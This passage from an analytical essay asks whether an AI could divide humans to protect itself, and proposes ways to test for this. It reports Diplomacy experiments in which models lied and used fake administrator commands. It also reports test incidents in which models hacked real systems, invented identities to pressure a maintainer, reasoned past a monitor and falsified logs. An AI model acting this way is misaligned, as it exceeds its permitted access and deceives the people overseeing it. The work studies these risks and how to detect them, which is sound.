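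*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports milder behavior. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 1,864 Diplomacy messages and found that more than 98% of each model's messages matched its stated objectives. The models mostly proposed deals that would benefit both sides. OpenAI's o1 planned well when players could not negotiate, but did much worse when they could. Both sets of results could be right, because a player can mean a promise when making it and break it a turn later.

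None of these figures measures how often a model told one rival something that contradicted what it told another. This is a serious gap, because that measurement would be the closest test of divide-and-rule. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that researchers have studied who wins such games much more than how the players negotiate.

One of the experiments by Duffy and colleagues does resemble the situation of an AI facing a joint shutdown. They set up a game in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey a single phase of negotiations to win some of them over. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy rarely worked. Lies worked 11% of the time, and fake administrator commands to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time.

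If six opponents each had an independent 11% chance of being swayed by a lie, at least one would be swayed about half the time, which could be enough to prevent a shutdown that needed all six. But the researchers counted any softening as a success, even a move from "enemy" to "unfriendly", and a slightly less hostile government might still cut off the power. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, a small model that may be much easier to fool than an experienced diplomat. The fake command exploited a weakness of language models, so it is better evidence of an AI's chances against other AIs than against people.

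The games also offer a little evidence on whether being liked helps a player. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, while the other players regarded Kimi-K2 much less favourably, yet the two finished with almost the same average score. When the researchers banned negotiation, o3 did clearly better than Kimi-K2. They suggest that o3's good relations had made it less likely to take territory from allies, so being liked may have lowered its score when negotiation was allowed.

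The game Diplomacy is much simpler than politics. Its rules require players to compete, only one side can win outright, and players can't shut down an AI that betrays them. A politician who feels cheated can publish the messages, go to court or remember the betrayal for 20 years. People can also expose a deception by comparing what they were told. Suppose an AI tells each official a different story, and each pair of officials independently has a 2% chance of comparing stories. The chance that at least one pair does so is about 6% with three officials, who form three pairs, and about 60% with ten officials, who form 45.

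The players were also following instructions. Duffy and colleagues made models more aggressive just by rewriting the prompt. The strongest version told them their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral-Small's orders that kept units in place fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten with that prompt, up from three. If a model betrays its allies after being told to conquer Europe, that shows it can do so, but not that it would without such an instruction.

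### What misbehaving models have done on their own

There is no known published case of an AI system setting human groups against each other to gain power for itself. This is only partly reassuring. An AI whose owner can switch off every copy has little to gain from dividing people, so even a badly misaligned model might not try it yet. A successful attempt might also be mistaken for an ordinary quarrel.

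The closest evidence comes from models that attacked real computer systems. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026. In each, the company was testing a Claude model's hacking skills by asking it to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

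In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public code library that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or similar credential that the model used to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran that situation, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

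Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to coordinate with other AIs or hide what they had done. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as bad. Anthropic was investigating its own products, though it had also signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation.

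These findings are evidence against the view that the incidents were early attempts to take power. But they somewhat support the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and to pay for the number it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment companies. It sought money only as a step towards finishing a test.

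Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Adjusting a story to the audience is a basic skill for dividing people, although here the researchers had created the two audiences. Its reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which accepted that the environment was simulated, so a model can get past its overseers without trying to hide anything.

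A fifth incident did involve deliberate deception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the person in charge of the project to approve the code, but that person refused.

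Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it could harm a real person and went ahead anyway. When Anthropic replayed the episode from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The behaviour therefore varies a lot between models, and training may be able to reduce it.

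In this case, Mythos 5 invented agreement rather than disagreement, to make one person believe that several others supported a change. It did this without anyone suggesting it, and an AI that can invent supporters can also invent enemies. But Mythos 5 was trying to complete a test, not to keep people from uniting against it.

A reckless model could still divide people if division helped with its task. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to get a planning application approved, and two local groups have joined forces to oppose it. An agent like Mythos 5 might invent residents who spread rumours about one group to the other. Nobody would have asked for that, and the AI would have no goal beyond getting the application approved. This would be misaligned behaviour that exploits human divisions, but the company would gain the power. It seems more likely to happen first than an AI dividing governments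 for its own benefit.

### People who defended an AI without its asking

An AI may also gain human allies without trying to recruit them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a warm and often flattering style, had many devoted users. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some of them protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT. Users campaigned again, and thousands signed petitions, but OpenAI removed the model in February. The company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

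Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned this. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' ratings of its answers, and in April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made it too eager to please. Training a model to be liked can also lead users to defend it. People ended up on opposite sides without any scheming by the model. Several families were suing OpenAI over deaths they blamed on GPT-4o, while some users were begging the company to keep it.

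The episode fits the rival views better than divide-and-rule. GPT-4o gained its supporters by being pleasant and useful to them, which is how the patient AI would gain support in the argument for being useful to everyone. The quarrel over its retirement came from people's own attachments and grievances, as we would expect on the rivalry view. The episode also shows that a small minority can have some influence, because OpenAI brought the model back once.

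That influence had limits. Restoring an old model for subscribers cost OpenAI little in 2025, and the users' only real threat was to cancel their subscriptions. They couldn't keep the servers running after the company decided to stop. A few devoted engineers at OpenAI might have been able to do more than thousands of outside petitioners. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, as Agent-4 publishes its own in the AI Futures Project's scenario, users could have rented computers and kept GPT-4o running without having to persuade the company.

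## Warning signs, and how to tell them from ordinary disagreement

People fought over GPT-4o without any scheming on its part, so a quarrel about an AI is very weak evidence of the AI's intentions. Investigators would have to look at what the AI itself recommends, and to whom. An AI using divide-and-rule would have to do particular things to benefit from human division, and investigators could look for those.

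### Six signs and their innocent causes

Each sign in the table follows from something a dependent AI would want, such as spare hosts or suppliers who distrust each other, but each also has an everyday explanation. One of the most common explanations is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

| What the AI does | Who could notice | Innocent cause | Comparison that would help |
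|---|---|---|---|
| Tells rival factions things that can't all be true | Its developer, or rivals who compare notes | Sycophancy | Ask the same question on behalf of each faction |
| Advises each faction against joint inspections or a joint shutdown | Officials who ask for its advice | The agreement really is weak, or the official already dislikes it | Ask about a similar agreement that doesn't affect the AI |
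| Offers exclusive help to a faction that is falling behind | That faction, or the developer | Its users ask for more, or the developer wants their business | Make identical requests as the leader and as the laggard |
| Tries to get itself installed with several hosts | Cloud companies and the developer's security staff | Customers want a back-up in case one site fails | See if it is as keen on back-ups that run a different AI |
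| Discredits the people who test it | The testers, or anyone who asks about them | Testers make mistakes and have conflicts of interest | Ask about testers with similar records who examine other systems |
| Pushes for automation that would end its need for people | Engineers and managers in factories and power companies | Users want to save money | See if it recommends replacing people even where that costs more |

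Advice to automate is probably the least informative of these warning signs, since a power company that asks an AI how to cut costs should expect it to suggest automation. It would be more suspicious if the AI kept recommending that the company remove the last few people who could switch it off, even though they cost little and did useful safety checks. A request for back-up sites is also ordinary, but a copy of the AI that nobody asked for is not, and security staff can check whether one exists.

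The signs also matter at different stages. Going by the earlier table, a search for new hosts would be most telling at the start, and a push for automation would be most telling once the AI needed humans only for physical work.

### Asking the same question for both sides

AI companies already compare the answers their models give to opposing sides in domestic politics. Anthropic has published assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and later automated the test to cover thousands of prompts. The test makes requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it. A biased model might write three full paragraphs for one side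 and a few bullet points for the other.

OpenAI has a similar test, on which GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves out answers that rely on web search and acknowledges that bias can vary across languages and cultures. Both limits matter here because two rival governments would probably question an AI in different languages, and its answers might draw on different news sources.

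Equal treatment is also hard to define. Anthropic uses an AI to grade the answers, and as a check it had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If an AI gave real help to one government and polite evasions to a rival government, a grader like this might miss the difference.

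An AI could also pass these tests while dividing people. Suppose it tells American officials that China will cheat on a shutdown agreement, and tells Chinese officials that America will, with equal care and detail. It has treated both sides equally, and both warnings could be true. Testers would learn more by asking in both conversations how likely each country is to cheat. If the AI tells American officials that China is 70% likely to cheat and America 10%, and tells Chinese officials the reverse, it can't believe both sets of estimates.

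Contradictions of this kind are common in AI systems that have no plan. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues gave AI models accounts of moral conflicts from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they weren't in the wrong. So an AI that tells two governments what each wants to hear may just be siding with whoever is talking to it, as it does in personal disputes.

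Testers could separate sycophancy from self-protection by varying whether an official favours an inspection agreement and what the inspectors would look at. The table shows how often three imaginary systems might advise the official to reject the agreement.

| Kind of system | AI's own data centres, official in favour | AI's own data centres, official against | Chemical plants, official in favour | Chemical plants, official against |
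|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Wary of all inspections | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Protecting itself | 60% | 80% | 10% | 80% |

An official who opposes an inspection agreement can't tell a sycophantic system from one protecting itself, because both agree with him 80% of the time. If he supports the agreement, the sycophantic system goes along with him, but the self-protecting one argues against the inspection if it involves its own data centres.

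Even this result could have an innocent explanation: data centres may be harder to inspect than chemical plants, or the developer may have told the AI to protect its trade secrets. Testers could ask the AI about inspecting another company's data centres, and ask other companies' models about inspecting its developer's. If every model objected to every data centre inspection, the most likely explanation would be a real weakness in data centre inspection agreements, though models trained on similar text could also share a mistake.

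With 100 answers in each column, a difference between 10% and 60% would be easy to find, because it is far too big to be chance. If the AI shifted its advice only from 10% to 15%, the same test would detect the change about one time in five, and testers would need roughly 680 answers per column to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer could collect that many overnight, but an official who asks the question twice would not be able to notice the shift.

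Comparisons could also sometimes reveal when an AI leaves out information, such as a fact that would clear up a misunderstanding between two countries. Testers could give the AI a long file on a foreign intrusion, including one document showing that it was an accident, and ask for a summary. They could then repeat the test with a factory accident that had no political importance. If the AI left out the crucial document much more often when it would have calmed a dispute between governments, poor summarising would be a less likely explanation.

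### How much one sign should change the odds

Suppose that 1% of the AI systems advising governments are deliberately dividing them. This figure is invented because there is no known case. Suppose that 60% of the systems doing this tell rivals incompatible things, and that 10% of the other systems do too, mostly because they are sycophantic. Telling rivals incompatible things is then six times as common among the systems that are deliberately dividing governments as among the others.

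Out of 1,000 systems, ten would be dividing people, and six of those would show the warning sign. So would 99 of the 990 systems that were not dividing people. Only six of the 105 systems showing the sign, or 5.7%, would be dividing people.

Each warning sign multiplies the odds of deliberate division by how many times likelier the sign is with deliberate division than without it. The starting odds are 1 to 99, so one sign that is six times as likely under deliberate division raises them to 6 to 99. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise them to 36 to 99, a probability of 26.7%.

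A second sign adds much less evidence if it shares a cause with the first. Suppose an AI that contradicts itself also advises each government against a shutdown treaty. If officials on both sides already distrust the treaty, a sycophantic AI will produce both signs. Among systems that contradict themselves, perhaps 90% of those exploiting divisions would also advise against the treaty, compared with 75% of the others. The advice is therefore only 1.2 times as likely from a system that is exploiting divisions, and it raises the probability of exploitation from 5.7% to 6.8%.

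| What testers find | Probability of deliberate division |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| One sign | 5.7% |
| One sign, and a second with a common cause | 6.8% |
| Two independent signs | 26.7% |
| One sign, but not a second, independent one | 2.6% |

These results depend heavily on the starting figure. If only one system in 1,000 were dividing people, two independent signs would raise the probability to 3.5%.

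A good comparison can be stronger evidence than a long list of signs. Suppose testers vary the official's opinion and the thing under inspection, ruling out most innocent causes, so that only 1% of innocent systems still look suspicious, along with 50% of systems that are dividing people. A suspicious result is then 50 times as likely from a dividing system as from an innocent one. It raises the probability of division from 1% to 34%, more than the two uncontrolled signs did together.

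A probability of 5.7% is too low to justify an accusation, but it can justify a closer look. A further check that could prevent the harm is worth doing if the harm would be at least 18 times as great as the burden of the check. Rerunning a few thousand questions easily meets that standard, but switching off a system that hospitals depend on might not.

### A false alarm over pacing AI

The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development shows how easily ordinary politics can look suspicious. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits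 on how fast AIs improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that the biggest companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models could not. In September he had also written that METR, the group Amodei wanted as an evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length.

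Here, someone is arguing against joint limits on AI and someone is discrediting the testers. There are plenty of human reasons for both. A careless investigator could count these as two warning signs, and treating them as independent would give the 26.7% calculated above.

Some of those reasons are commercial. Townhall's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that a federal approval process would protect it from start-ups and from Meta's downloadable models. Others concern the testers' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. People would ask about such connections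 in any industry, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

The quarrel also began before the proposals. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covered an exchange in August, and its title compares Amodei's approach to the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that it was too simple to see all regulation as either a brake on technology or a protection for ordinary people, because the effect depends on what the rules require.

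These causes also make the two signs far from independent. Someone who thinks the rules would protect large companies will naturally distrust the evaluators who would help enforce them. Once we know that Sacks opposes the plan, we learn almost nothing more from his doubts about METR.

Treating these people's opinions as warning signs is also a more basic mistake, because the signs concern what an AI does. The opinions would be evidence about an AI only if it had helped to spread them, for example by telling each camp incompatible stories about the other. Nothing published suggests that. Sacks even told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for permission, which an AI trying to avoid restrictions would be unlikely to want people to hear.

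Criticism also came from the other direction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but worries that it is too weak. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk reports and suspects that a determined company could game them without much difficulty. The argument has also developed as people responded to each other. Townhall complained in September that Amodei's first essay said nothing about product liability. The second says that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause.

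Treating this dispute as a warning sign would shield METR from fair questions about its independence and encourage each camp to accuse the other of being fooled by an AI. People would then be more divided and less willing to listen if someone later found real evidence.

### Why no single faction may see the pattern

Each faction normally sees only its own conversations with an AI. Suppose an AI warns five governments that their neighbours would break a shutdown agreement. Each government sees sensible caution, perhaps only twice as likely to come from an AI trying to divide them as from an honest one. Its estimate of the chance that the AI is trying to divide them rises from 1% to 2%, and it does nothing. If the governments pooled what they had heard, and the five warnings were independent evidence, the estimate would be 24%. It should be lower than that because the warnings come from one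 system and so share some causes. But by comparing the warnings, the governments would also discover any contradictions, which none could have found alone.

Governments have good reasons not to pool their conversations. An official who asks an AI how to respond if an ally cheats will not want the ally to read the question. A trusted outsider could avoid this problem by asking the AI invented questions on behalf of each government, without seeing any real ones.

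The AI's developer is usually in the best position to see the whole pattern, but it would be investigating its own product. It can also lose sight of copies that run on other people's computers. The records may also be unreliable. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anyone comparing an AI's advice to different factions would need records that the AI couldn't change.

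Outside evaluators could do this work if they had enough access. Under Amodei's September plan, they would have nearly the same access as employees, check how a company trains and uses its models, and report incidents (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to doing the same. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given them everything it promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

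Companies can also test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic found that every model it examined from either company was sycophantic to some degree, except OpenAI's o3. If companies did this regularly, they could include questions from opposed governments. Competition law complicates closer cooperation, so Amodei has asked the US government to mediate or at least enable talks between companies. But Sacks's charge of a "cartel" is about companies agreeing how fast to develop AI, so sharing safety test results should be easier to defend.

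Governments would need to know about safety incidents and dangerous capabilities before they could warn each other. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report either. The voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September doesn't require them to notify regulators. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies, but several ministries and agencies supervise them, and no central body specialises in AI safety.

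### The US-China incident channel

The announcements of the incident channel that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 show how a harmless difference in wording could cause a false alarm. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on a dialogue about "Super Intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout. The two texts otherwise describe the same dialogue and channel in almost the same words. The difference comes from Donald Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", but a program that looked for inconsistencies might flag it.

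The US and Chinese governments have yet to say which incidents would warrant using the hotline. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that the hotline could also carry warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world. In November an investor quoted by The Straits Times asked who would staff each end.

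Most of these triggers involve visible damage. An AI that gave two governments subtly incompatible advice might cause no visible damage until their agreement collapsed, so it could stay below any threshold based on harm. Another part of the talks may suit this problem better. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The two governments could agree on a set of paired questions, put them to the same models in English and Chinese, and exchange only the scores.

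A warning sent through the channel would also meet the distrust it was meant to reduce. If Washington told Beijing that a leading Chinese model was turning the two countries against each other, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attempt to discredit a competitor. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and China called the accusation groundless (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing would have less need to trust Washington if the warning came with a test that Chinese engineers could repeat.

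If nobody raises the alarm until an AI has spread across many countries, the remaining ways to stop it are much worse. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three last resorts: knocking out electronics with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software or another AI to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer concluded that the existing technical options might not be enough, and the first two would also do enormous damage to people. A nuclear explosion in space could look like the start of a war, so the government planning it would first have to convince its rivals that the target was an AI.
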